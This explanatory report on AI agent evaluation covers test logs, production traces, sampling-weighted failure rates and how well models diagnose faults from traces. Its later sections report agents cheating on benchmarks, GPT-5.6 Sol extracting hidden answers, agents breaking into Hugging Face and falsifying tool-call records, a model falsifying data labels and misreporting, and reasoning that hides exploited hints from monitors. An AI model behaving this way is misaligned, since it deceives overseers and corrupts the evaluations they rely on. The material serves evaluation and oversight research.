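results    pass rate; numbers of scored and unscored samples
samples
├── id refund-before-return, epoch 1
│     input    the customer's request
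│     target   no refund until the return arrives
│     events   model, tool, model, tool, model, score
│     output   the final answer
│     scores   refund_policy: incorrect, with an explanation
│     store    data the task saved at the end of the run
├── id refund-before-return, epoch 2
│     ...
└── id damaged-parcel, epoch 1
      ...
```

The `eval` part also shows whether the code had uncommitted changes, in which case the commit alone doesn't identify what ran. The log's overall status is "success" if the evaluation finished, even if every refund was wrong, much as an "Unset" span means only that a step finished.

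The events within each run record similar information to OpenTelemetry's spans, in more detail in places, and Inspect uses parent identifiers to group them in a tree. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event*, a tool event records how many bytes the software cut from a long result. An approval event includes the approver, the decision, an explanation and the approver's view of the tool call. An investigator could therefore check whether an employee who approved "Refund $240?" also saw the words "not received".

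The log is not quite complete by default. UK AISI's *Log Files* explains that Inspect keeps the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail, unless the tester asks for all of them. The `store` field contains only what the task's code puts there, so if the shop wants the refund row in the log, that code has to copy it from the test database before the software deletes the database.

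**Combining repeated attempts.** UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations* describes how Inspect averages the attempts at each test case, then averages across the cases. Suppose an agent attempts two cases 20 times each. In the first, a customer requests a refund before the return arrives, and the agent passes 18 attempts. The second involves a damaged parcel and needs an LLM judge, which gives a readable verdict on only 10 attempts. The agent passes two of those. The case averages are 90 and 20 percent, so the result is 55 percent. Pooling the 30 scored attempts would give 67 percent, because the first case has more of them and would count for more.

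Inspect can also combine attempts using other measures, such as `pass_at_5`, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds. The first case would score 100 percent, since any five of its 20 attempts include at least three passes. This measure might suit a coding agent whose user can pick the best of five programs, but it is wrong for refunds, because every wrong payment costs the shop money.

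**Failed graders.** UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* separates failures of the agent from failures of the judge. If the agent's answer lacks the required format, scorers that look for that format mark it incorrect. If Inspect can't find a verdict in the judge's output, it leaves the run unscored and excludes it from the pass rate. UK AISI explains that Inspect combines the attempts at each sample before counting scored and unscored samples, and that its built-in methods of combining them leave out unscored attempts. The damaged-parcel case would therefore count as one scored sample even though half of its attempts have no score, and a reader would have to check the individual attempts to see this.

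If a tester finds a mistake in a grader and corrects a score, Inspect keeps the old score and records who changed it and why. It also recalculates the pass rate by default.

### Test logs compared with production traces

The two records differ mostly because of what each operator knows beforehand. A tester chooses the cases and the number of attempts, while the shop doesn't know who will write to its agent.

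| | Inspect log | Production trace with `gen_ai` names |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All attempts at all cases in a task | One run |
| Expected result | `target`, for each case | None |
| Messages and tool results | Part of the log | Opt-in |
| Repeated messages | One copy, with references to it | A full copy in each model call |
| Code version | Git commit and package versions | `gen_ai.agent.version`, if the shop updates it |
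| Human approval | Standard event | No standard name |
| Corrected score | Earlier values, author and reason | A new event, with no standard link to the old one |
| Number of runs that should exist | Known from the configuration | Unknown without another source, such as a ledger |

UK AISI reports that storing each message once, together with better compression, made logs of typical agent tests about ten times smaller. It estimates greater savings for longer runs, where the repeated text would otherwise grow with the square of the number of steps.

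Inspect can also export a run's complete configuration to a file and start a new run from it. A production trace rarely contains enough information to start a new run, because the customer, the databases and the payment service are outside the harness's control.

### How a live failure becomes a test case

Drupal, a system for managing websites, has a module that imports `gen_ai` spans from a live site and groups them into conversations and agent runs, according to Drupal's *Production traces*. A reviewer labels each one "pass", "fail" or "defer" and can then add it to a dataset of test questions or to a "gold set" for judges.

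The dataset tests the agent by giving it only the input from a run to attempt again. The gold set tests the judge, which grades the finished run again so that its grade can be compared with the human label. The refund run could go in both, to check whether a new version of the agent still pays the refund and whether a judge flags the payment.

To turn the refund run into a test question, the shop needs more than the customer's message:

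- **The request**, with the customer's details replaced by invented ones.
- **The environment as it was at 14:02.** The test database needs a return with the status "not received", even if the parcel has since arrived.
- **The expected result.** A person has to write this, because the trace shows only what the agent did. Here it would be that the agent pays nothing and tells the customer that the return hasn't arrived.
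- **A grader** that compares the result with that expectation.

Without content capture, the shop has none of the text it needs and would have to reconstruct the request from memory or the customer's emails.

The shop should then run the test on the version of the agent that failed. If that agent passes every time, the test may have left out whatever caused the fault, such as a stale note in memory, or the fault may be rare. An agent that makes the mistake in 5 percent of attempts has a 36 percent chance of passing 20 in a row. The shop would need 59 attempts to bring the chance of missing such a fault below 5 percent. One clean run after a fix is also poor evidence that the fix worked, since an agent that still had this fault would pass a single attempt 95 percent of the time.

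It also makes sense to add a matching case in which the return has arrived. Otherwise an agent that refuses every refund would get full marks.

### Using one grader in both settings

A grader can score live runs only if it doesn't need the expected result. In AG2, each grader's code lists the inputs it uses. A grader that lists only the trace can score both test and live runs, while one that also lists the expected result needs a test case. The check of the refund rule needs only the trace.

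UK AISI and the company Meridian Labs built Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for this kind of reuse. Its graders, called scanners, are functions that read the record of a run. UK AISI says a scanner can examine runs during a test, examine stored logs later, or serve as the task's scorer. Meridian Labs' *Importing Transcripts* describes how Scout imports production traces from monitoring products such as LangSmith and Logfire. According to Meridian Labs, the root of each LangSmith trace becomes one transcript, and the model and tool calls beneath it become events. The shop could therefore write its refund check once and use it on both tests and live orders.

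The conversion can still lose information that the grader needs. If the test log has the full result of the lookup and the production trace has a shortened one, the same code will give better grades in testing than in production. A simple precaution is to grade the test log only after removing everything that the production trace lacks.

Live text also needs more careful handling. Inspect's judge marks a correct answer with "GRADE: C", and a customer could write the same thing in a message. Inspect therefore takes the last grade in the judge's output. Its default prompts also surround each piece of text with markers that contain a new random code, so that nobody can forge a marker in advance. Because this makes every prompt slightly different, grading an old run again may not give exactly the same result.

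The shop can also use tests to evaluate the check it runs on live orders, because the tester knows what should have happened. It can grade each test run twice, once with the live check and once with an end-state check that has access to the expected result. If the live check passes runs that the end-state check fails, it is probably missing the same kinds of mistakes in production.

### Estimating the failure rate from a sample of runs

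Grading every live run with an LLM judge or a person is expensive, so teams tend to grade only the runs that look suspicious and a small share of the rest. This is a good way to find failures but gives a misleading failure rate.

Suppose the shop's agent completes 100,000 runs in a month. A filter flags 2,000 of them, perhaps because customers complained, and the shop keeps all 2,000. It also keeps a random 1 percent of the other 98,000. Graders then examine every run the shop kept.

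| | All runs | Kept | Chance of selection | Failures found | Weight | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 600 | 1 | 600 |
| Not flagged | 98,000 | 980 | 0.01 | 49 | 100 | 4,900 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,980 | | 649 | | 5,500 |

The raw failure rate is 649 out of 2,980, or 21.8 percent. This is far too high because flagged runs make up two thirds of the kept runs but only 2 percent of all runs. To correct this, the shop weights each run by the inverse of its chance of selection. Each unflagged run it kept represents 100 runs, so the 49 failures among them represent 4,900. Adding the 600 failures among flagged runs gives an estimated 5,500 failures in 100,000 runs, or 5.5 percent.

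In general, if *y*ᵢ is 1 when run *i* failed and 0 when it passed, and *π*ᵢ is the chance that the shop kept that run, the estimate is

*p̂* = Σ (*y*ᵢ / *π*ᵢ) ÷ Σ (1 / *π*ᵢ)

where both sums cover only the runs the shop kept and graded. In this example, the second sum is 2,000 × 1 + 980 × 100 = 100,000, the true number of runs.

The weighted figures also show that the filter caught 600 of an estimated 5,500 failures, or about 11 percent. The raw counts make the filter look much more effective, since 600 of the 649 failures the graders found were in flagged runs.

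A raw failure rate can also change when the agent hasn't. If the shop kept 10 percent of unflagged runs instead of 1 percent, it would keep 9,800 of them and expect to find 490 failures. The raw rate would fall from 21.8 to 9.2 percent, and someone might wrongly credit a new prompt for the drop. The weighted estimate would still be about 5.5 percent.

The estimate is less precise than it looks, because it depends mostly on 49 failures, each of which adds 0.1 percentage points. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 4.2 to 6.8 percent. The shop has already graded every flagged run, so to halve the interval's width it would have to grade roughly four times as many unflagged runs.

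The method works only if every run has some chance of selection and the shop knows that chance. If the shop kept only flagged runs, no weighting could recover the other 4,900 failures. The sampling software should record the chance on each trace when it makes the decision, for example as `shop.sampling.probability`, because people may not remember the settings a few months later. If a run could have been kept for several reasons, the software should record its overall chance of selection.

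A weighted estimate can become biased again if some of the selected traces are never graded. Long runs may be more likely to lose spans or exceed a judge's time limit, and if they also fail more often, leaving out the ungraded ones will make the estimated failure rate too low. Weighting also doesn't correct the judge's mistakes.

If a program can check a rule, the shop can avoid the problem by grading runs before it discards any traces. The refund check takes so little compute that the shop can run it on all 100,000 runs, keep every score, and delete most of the traces. It would need the weighted estimate only for questions that require a judge or a person.

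## How well failures can be found by reading traces

A final score can be wrong in either direction. An agent can pass a test by copying the answer or fail one because its web browser crashed. Neither run looks unusual in a table of results, so someone has to read the trace to find out what happened. People can read the traces of a few dozen runs themselves, but for thousands they need a language model to do most of the reading. How well that works depends heavily on the question they ask it.

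### What a leaderboard's logs contained

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard publicly compares agents on nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes 21,730 runs with nine models, which cost about $40,000. The leaderboard has since grown, and *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) counts 29,923 runs across 54 models, with each result recorded as a pass or fail.

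Kapoor and colleagues also kept the logs and searched some of them with Docent, a tool in which a language model looks for behaviour the user describes in writing. They described six kinds of behaviour: breaking an instruction, misusing a tool, recovering from an error, checking a result, hitting a barrier in the environment, and cheating. GPT-5 then read 1,634 runs from three benchmarks. The tasks are web research in AssistantBench, writing scientific programs in SciCode, and reproducing the results of published papers in CORE-Bench.

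In eight AssistantBench cases, the agent cheated by finding the benchmark's answers online, in a copy of the dataset or in a research paper. On SciCode and CORE-Bench, some agents cheated by writing plausible values straight into a program so that it would pass the tests. A grader that only compares the final answer with the expected one would give these runs full marks.

Failures that get the same score can do different amounts of harm. A web benchmark gives zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's credit card details while trying. The logs included agents that booked flights with the wrong card. For the shop, failing to reply to a customer and wrongly paying out 240 dollars would each count as one failure, but the second costs much more.

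**Broken tasks.** AssistantBench requires agents to return a blank answer if they can't find the information. The harness (which Kapoor and colleagues call a scaffold) instead required them to return an answer and set a separate field to "false". Some models therefore explained why they weren't answering, and the grader marked the explanation as a wrong answer. The benchmark also forbids guessing, and some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, withheld correct answers because they weren't sure they had enough evidence.

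**Harness faults.** Model providers refuse calls from customers who send too many at once. If the harness neither retries the call nor reports the refusal, the benchmark records a wrong answer even though the model never had a proper chance to respond.

The most serious fault was in a harness for TAU-bench, a customer service benchmark. The harness, from the benchmark's official repository, gave the model worked examples to imitate, and these included tasks from the test itself. The researchers discovered this by analysing the logs after they had spent about $1,000 on the runs, and they threw the results out. They would have had little reason to look if they had seen only the scores, since a leak like this makes the agents seem better.

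The next table shows how often GPT-5 flagged three of the behaviours. The first number in each cell is the percentage of failed runs it flagged, and the second is the percentage of passed runs.

| Behaviour | AssistantBench | SciCode | CORE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken instruction | 67 / 45 | 11 / 0 | 63 / 28 |
| Tool error | 32 / 25 | 98 / 100 | 90 / 84 |
| Barrier in the environment | 56 / 2 | 44 / 28 | 40 / 11 |

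Tool errors are a poor sign of failure, and an alert for every one would be close to useless on SciCode. Nearly every SciCode run had at least one tool error, including all the runs that passed, because agents often recover from them. Fewer than 10 percent of SciCode runs solved a whole task, so the researchers counted a run as passed if it solved any part.

Barriers, such as a crashed browser or a missing file, look much more important, but the AssistantBench gap between 56 and 2 percent results largely from the definition used. The written description for that benchmark covered only runs that ended without a final answer, and such runs can hardly pass. The CORE-Bench gap is better evidence, although harder tasks may need more software and so run into more barriers.

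### One model, three time horizons

How a tester treats cheating can greatly change the headline result. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, had this problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026).

METR reports a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task that the model can complete half the time. To calculate this for GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave it over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same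 harness.

The result depends on what METR does with those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The values differ so much because they depend on how the tester counts runs in which the model cheats. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, solving two honestly, failing two, and cheating on six. Its success rate is 20 percent if the cheating runs count as failures, 80 percent if they count as successes, and 50 percent if the tester leaves them out. The time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50 percent, so counting cheating runs differently on the longest tasks can change it a lot.

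METR doesn't consider any of the three values robust. Counting cheating runs as failures assumes that the model couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, which is unknown, and that METR found all the cheating, since a run with undetected cheating would still count as a success. Counting cheating runs as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, and the resulting 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Leaving the runs out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the upper end of that interval is almost 900 times the lower end.

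The amount of cheating may also depend on the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks, so another tester could get different values from the same model. METR concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals based on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, which METR describes as a check for confidential information. METR says it didn't change its conclusions in response to the review.

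### How accurately models find faults

Kapoor and colleagues had people check samples of the runs Docent flagged to see whether GPT-5 had applied the descriptions correctly. The reviewers agreed with 87 percent of 49 flags for broken instructions on AssistantBench and 94 percent of 36 on TAU-bench. They agreed with all 31 flags on CORE-Bench for agents that had checked their results.

These figures measure precision, the share of flags that are right. The researchers didn't measure recall, the share of real cases that get flagged, because they would have had to read long transcripts to find cases GPT-5 had missed. The eight cases of copied answers could therefore be an undercount. To measure recall, experts also have to label runs that the judge passed. AgentRewardBench, a 2025 benchmark, compares LLM judges with human experts in this way on runs by web agents.

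**Locating errors in annotated traces.** Looking for one described behaviour is easier than finding everything that went wrong. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested the harder task with 148 OpenTelemetry traces. Some came from agents that answered research questions on the web, and others from an agent that fixed software bugs. The researchers gave the bug-fixing agent extra constraints, such as a limit on output length, to provoke more mistakes.

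Four people with experience in software engineering and debugging marked 841 errors in the traces, an average of 5.7 per trace, and gave each a location and a category. The categories covered reasoning (such as inventing a tool result), planning (such as losing track of an instruction) and the system (such as a provider refusing a call). In one trace, the model wrote that it would now call a search agent, but its code only printed the task on the screen. That step could run without an error message, so a reader had to compare the stated plan with the code to notice the fault.

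The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11 percent for getting both the category and location of failures right. Some traces were too long for the models' context windows.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, with labels for the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step. The best of the paper's three methods identified the right agent in 53.5 percent of cases but the right step in only 14.2 percent. Some methods did worse than random guessing. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 were also too unreliable for practical use.

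**Diagnosing deliberate faults.** Both of those studies date from May 2025 and tested models that providers have since replaced. The August 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues (a different group, at the University of Toronto) included a newer model, DeepSeek-v4-pro. The researchers injected the faults themselves to avoid disputes over the correct answer. They ran five systems of three to five agents on the same five inputs, once with each of ten faults and once with none, which produced 250 faulty traces and 25 normal ones.

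DeepSeek-v4-pro's first guess at the fault type was right in 24.8 percent of faulty traces, compared with about 9 percent for random guessing. It identified the affected component, such as a particular tool, in 31 percent of the cases that had one, and both the type and the component in 22 percent. Smaller models mostly did worse.

These percentages don't measure how much models have improved since 2025, because the three studies set different tasks. In 2026, Chen and colleagues reported that an automated investigator found the decisive step in 30 percent of failed runs. Their task is closer to the Who&When task, but the systems and failures are different. The Toronto group tested only one frontier model, so a stronger one might do considerably better on the same traces.

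The overall percentages hide large differences between the ten faults. The last column shows how often the right fault was among DeepSeek-v4-pro's first three guesses, out of 25 traces each:

| Fault | Sign of it in the trace | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Tool returns an error | Error status | 24 |
| Request to another agent times out | Timeout error | 23 |
| Slow tool | Extra 15 seconds on a short step | 11 |
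| Task goes to the wrong agent | Unexpected recipient | 10 |
| Slow reply from another agent | Extra time on a step of variable length | 7 |
| Corrupted tool result | Wrong content | 4 |
| Call goes to the wrong tool | Unexpected tool | 3 |
| Repeated call | At least three identical calls | 2 |
| Bypassed guardrail | "Pass" for a forbidden request | 1 |
| Oversized response | Output over 1.3 times the normal size | 0 |

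The model found nearly all the faults that produced an explicit error, which ordinary monitoring software would also detect. It did badly on most faults that produced no explicit error. The refund run's fault is of this kind, since none of its six spans contains an error.

Repeated calls are easy to see in a trace, and Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, found 12 of the 25. A short program that counts identical calls would probably do better than either model, although it would need a list of calls that are supposed to repeat.

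**False alarms.** DeepSeek-v4-pro correctly classified 22 of the 25 normal runs, a false alarm rate of 12 percent. Because most live runs are good, even a low rate produces many false alarms. Suppose the shop used a reader with this rate on its 100,000 monthly runs, 5,500 of which are failures. Even if the reader caught 80 percent of the failures, which is generous, it would flag 4,400 bad runs and 11,340 good ones, so only 28 percent of its flags would be right.

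The 12 percent comes from 25 runs, so the true rate could be quite different. The same calculation explains why precision on a benchmark doesn't carry over to live traffic. Kapoor and colleagues looked for broken instructions in runs where such failures were common, and the same judge would have lower precision where they are rare.

### Why naming the failed step is harder

There are more ways to be wrong about which step failed than about whether the run failed. Whether the run failed has only two possible answers, while a representative trace in the Toronto study has 64 spans to choose from. Who&When shows the same pattern on a smaller scale between identifying the agent at fault and identifying the step, because a system has far fewer agents than steps.

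Many runs also contain several errors, most of which don't matter. The TRAIL traces have nearly six each, and the leaderboard's agents recovered from many of theirs. The reader has to find the error that decided the outcome, usually the earliest one whose correction would have let the run succeed. A trace can't directly show whether a correction would have worked, because it records only what happened. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that they could identify where agents failed but not whether fixing those failures would have led to success or just to another error. To find out, they would have had to save the agent and its environment at each failure, correct the error and continue the run, which was beyond their budget.

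The decisive step in the refund run is probably the model call that requested the payment, though a hurried reader might name the payment itself. Two careful readers could also disagree about whether to blame the model or the developer who let it pay refunds without a separate check.

The effects of a fault can appear far from its cause. Seyedghorban and colleagues point out that a wrong final output may come from a constraint an agent missed much earlier, or from a poor handover between agents. Their experiments with delays show how quickly a small cause can become hard to trace. In a simple two-agent system, delaying one message by a second lengthened the run by about 1.3 seconds on average. In ChatDev, the same delay lengthened runs far more, and nearly all the extra time was in other steps.

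In a similar example from the Toronto study, Zhang and colleagues delayed some replies between agents by 15 seconds, but the delayed step also included the other agent's own work, which varied in length. As a result, the step took anywhere from 3 seconds less to 26 seconds more than in a normal run. When they added the same delay to a tool call, the step took a median of 15 seconds longer. DeepSeek-v4-pro still missed more than half of these tool-call delays, which suggests that a clear signal is not always enough for a model to find a fault.

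Sometimes no single step caused the failure. Wang and colleagues describe orchestration faults, in which the plan that divides work between agents leaves out a subtask or gives two agents conflicting ones. Each agent may then do its own part correctly even though the task fails. If an investigator has to blame one agent or one step, the answer may lead the developer to fix the wrong thing.

### Whether richer traces help

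In the studies by Chen and colleagues and by Zhu and Pu, models located more faults when the trace also showed what the agents had received or chosen.

A fuller trace does not necessarily make failures easier to find. Zhang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-v4-pro the same traces in two forms. The raw form contained the full inputs and outputs, with a median length of about 108,000 tokens and a maximum of about 638,000. The compact form had one line per span, with its name, status, duration, output size, number of repeats and a short preview of the output. The model's first guess was right in 21.6 percent of cases with the raw traces and 24.8 percent with the compact ones. When it had three guesses, one was right in 36 percent of cases with the raw traces and 34 percent with the compact ones. Processing all the traces cost $16.45 in raw form and $1.91 in compact form.

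A preview can cut off an important detail, so it is sensible to start with the compact view and let the reader open the full text of any span.

*TraceSIR* (2026) also shortens traces before diagnosis. It uses three agents to convert long traces into a compact format, look for root causes, and write a report that can cover many runs. *TraceSIR* presents evidence that these reports are high quality, but a clear and useful-looking report can still name the wrong step. The method also depends on its underlying language model, particularly for complex code and specialised subjects.

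Giving the model a normal run for comparison can also help. When Zhang and colleagues added a fault-free trace of the same input, the share of cases in which Qwen3-14B had the right fault among its first three guesses rose by 10.7 percentage points, though smaller models gained less. The gain was 55 points for oversized responses and 35 for slow tools, because both are easy to recognise next to a normal trace.

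Comparison with a normal run didn't help with bypassed guardrails, because the guardrail in the normal run also returned "pass". For corrupted tool results, performance fell by 5 to 15 points. Plausible wrong results and harmless changes in wording both made the runs differ, and the models failed to distinguish the two.

In testing, the shop controls the database and can repeat a request, so it can produce matching normal runs. It rarely has a matching normal run for a live order, but it can use the refund rule as the reference instead.

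### What records showed in the Hugging Face investigation

Investigators of a real incident have no answer key to check their findings against, and their records may be incomplete. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers work with the records on its premises for six days in total. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains in detail what the researchers could and couldn't establish.

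The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They couldn't run the main model again because OpenAI had deactivated it. By linking messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them, they could reconstruct who had worked with whom and the order of the main events.

OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A set chosen this way is a poor basis for estimating how many agents took part. OpenAI later added a much broader set, selected by whether an agent had used the main message board, and METR revised its report significantly as a result.

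To check the final set, the researchers took a random sample of 100 messages and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. Because most of the transcripts were missing small parts, they estimated that the transcripts contained a bit over 90 percent of it. Some communication had also taken place outside the board.

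The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The researchers reconstructed these and checked their method against exact times for 20 tool calls. The reconstructed times were enough to establish the general sequence of events, but small differences in timing are uncertain.

In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had falsified some tool calls, so the record showed a different command from the one that ran. All the cases the researchers found were small, obvious tests. They couldn't rule out subtler ones, because successful tampering might leave no sign. Their automated search had also missed some cases they knew about from other evidence. A record that the agents couldn't alter would have removed much of this doubt.

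Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the researchers relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. They used roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI for this and other experiments. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to check. One agent missed a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

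METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, its summary didn't make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers had a second agent review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious. Some of the agents involved in the incident also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the researchers couldn't rule out that the model had deliberately misled them, although they found no specific evidence of this.

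METR believes that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that nobody could have read so much material by hand in the time available. It gives no error rate for its analysis agents, so the investigation can't be compared with the benchmark scores. The estimate of how many agents took part seems to be one of the more trustworthy findings, because it rests on a large set of messages and transcripts that the researchers checked by sampling. A single anecdote that an analysis agent picked out and summarised is much weaker evidence, especially when nobody had time to read the full transcript behind it.

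## Kinds of reasoning that appear in a trace

The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in read the agents' reasoning on OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI's ordinary customers can't read it. If a shop finds what looks like reasoning in one of its own traces, the text may be another model's summary, a progress note for the shop's customer, or a justification that the agent generated after the money was sent.

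### Seven kinds of text

People use the word "reasoning" loosely for all of the following:

| Text | Who can read it | Place in an OpenTelemetry trace | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chain of thought | The provider, or whoever runs the model | `reasoning` part of a model call's output message | What the model generated before it acted, and possibly why it acted |
| Provider's summary of it | Customers who request it | Usually the same `reasoning` part | The main points of the raw text, as another model selected them |
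| Encrypted reasoning item | Only the provider, although the customer may store it | No readable part, only a token count on the `chat` span | That the model reasoned, and roughly how much |
| Commentary during the run | The shop, and its customer if the harness displays it | `text` part of an output message | What the agent told people while it worked |
| Plan in a file | Anyone with access to the file | Arguments of the tool call that wrote it | That the agent saved this plan at this time |
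| Message to another agent | The recipient, and whoever runs either agent | Arguments of the tool call that sent it, or the recipient's input messages | What the sender told the recipient |
| Explanation after the act | The user | `text` part of a later output message | What the agent told the user about its work |

Apart from the token count, everything in the third column is content, so a trace with default settings contains none of it.

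The typed `reasoning` part separates raw reasoning and summaries from other text, but not from each other. A shop that stores summaries should mark them, for example with `shop.reasoning.form = summary`. Otherwise an investigator may mistake a summary for the full text and draw unwarranted conclusions from what it omits.

Commentary and final answers are both `text` parts, so software can confuse them. OpenAI's developer documentation describes an optional field, `phase`, that marks a message as `commentary` or `final_answer`. It warns that if the harness drops this value, some workflows may mistake an introductory remark for a final answer. Similarly, if a run stops early, a grader that takes the last text it finds may grade a remark such as "I'll check your return now" as the final answer.

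An explanation that an agent gives after acting is usually weak evidence of why it acted, because the model generates it with the outcome already in its input. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test by the outside evaluator Apollo Research in which Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. When asked follow-up questions, the model sometimes repeated the false claims to a human or withheld a correction. Newer models may be worse in this respect. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.

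### What OpenAI and Anthropic return to customers

OpenAI's API never returns the raw reasoning. Developers get a summary only if they request one with the `summary` setting. The response includes the number of reasoning tokens, which OpenAI bills as output.

OpenAI returns the reasoning itself as an item that the customer can store but not read. If OpenAI isn't storing the conversation, the item includes the reasoning in encrypted form. The harness sends the item back with the tool's result so that the model can continue its reasoning.

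This leaves the customer's record of the model's input incomplete. A turn is one user message and everything the agent does in response. By default, GPT-5.6 models receive their available reasoning from earlier turns as well as the current one, while earlier models received only the current turn's. A trace can therefore contain every readable message the harness sent and still lack text that influenced the next step. The `reasoning.context` field in each response shows which setting applied, so it is worth recording.

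Encrypted items also complicate reruns. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI removes a reasoning item if anyone has edited the content before it. Suppose an investigator changes the lookup's result to "received" and repeats the refund run's last model call to see whether the final answer changes. The reasoning from the second model call comes after the edit, so OpenAI would remove it. If the answer changed, the investigator couldn't tell whether the new result or the missing reasoning had caused it. The response lists such removals in the `input_transformations` field. OpenAI also removes items from another organisation, so an outside auditor using its own account couldn't continue the shop's run with the reasoning intact.

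OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that the company hides raw reasoning because someone could train a second model on it and obtain similar abilities without the safeguards. Raw reasoning is especially useful for this because it can contain information that the final answer leaves out, which is also why an investigator would want it. In an internal OpenAI test, automated attackers recovered hidden reasoning from GPT-6 Astra in 54.0 percent of attempts on average, compared with 0.2 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, which had updated safeguards.

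Anthropic has returned less of its models' reasoning with each generation. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full "thinking", Anthropic's word for reasoning, while Claude 4 models return a summary and put the full text, encrypted, in a field named `signature`. On Claude 5 and later models, Anthropic hides the summary too unless the developer sets `display` to `summarized`. A developer who upgraded from an early Claude 4 model to one of these without changing this setting would have no readable reasoning in traces recorded after the upgrade.

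The version of Anthropic's *Extended thinking* written for the Claude 4 models explains that a different model summarizes the reasoning and that the reasoning model doesn't see the summary. In the rare cases where customers needed the full text, they had to ask the sales team. An older version says that if Anthropic's safety systems flag a passage of reasoning, the customer receives some or all of it encrypted. Investigators may therefore be unable to read the passages they most want to see.

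Outside evaluators can read only the reasoning that the provider agrees to share. Apollo Research could read Astra's raw reasoning for two of its three days of testing. It had no such access for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it used figures from the older GPT-5.5 when comparing how often the models mentioned being tested. A team that runs an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) on its own computers can record every token the model generates.

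### How researchers test faithfulness

Reasoning is faithful if it states the considerations which in fact produced the action. Reading alone can't establish this, since a false account can be just as fluent as a true one. Researchers instead plant an influence they control and check whether the reasoning mentions it:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer, say B.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, say D.
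3. Keep the cases in which the answer switched from B to D.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

Some answers switch by chance, and the score should allow for this. Suppose each question has four options, and with the hint, 40 out of 100 answers switch to the hinted option and about 5 switch to each of the other two. About 5 of the 40 would probably have switched to the hinted option anyway, so the hint caused about 35 switches. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 14 of the 40 cases, the adjusted score is 14 out of 35, or 40 percent, instead of 14 out of 40, or 35 percent.

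Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied this design with six kinds of hint. One stated that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and another claimed that the model had gained unauthorised access to the correct one. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39 percent of the time. The unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than the faithful reasoning, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

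In a second experiment, the researchers trained models in settings that rewarded them for choosing a wrong answer that a hint pointed to. The models learned to exploit the hints in over 99 percent of cases, but in most of the settings they mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time. A monitor that read only their reasoning would have missed nearly all of this cheating.

The models in that study are now old, and answering exam questions is very different from handling refunds as an agent. The test also covers only the influence that the researcher planted, so reasoning that mentions the hint can still omit something else. But a low score is hard to dismiss, because the comparison shows that the hint changed the answers.

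A customer who runs this test on a model that returns only summaries of its reasoning can't tell why a summary doesn't mention the hint. The model may have left the hint out of its reasoning, or the summarising model may have cut it.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability

OpenAI measures a related property that it calls monitorability, which is whether a monitor (a reader of traces that looks for misconduct) can infer what a model did from its reasoning. Its tests of Astra used GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor and came mostly from a suite by Guan and colleagues (2025), which has three designs:

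- **Intervention tests** change something in the agent's environment, for example by adding a hint. The monitor has to determine whether the change influenced the answer.
- **Process tests** use problems with few possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
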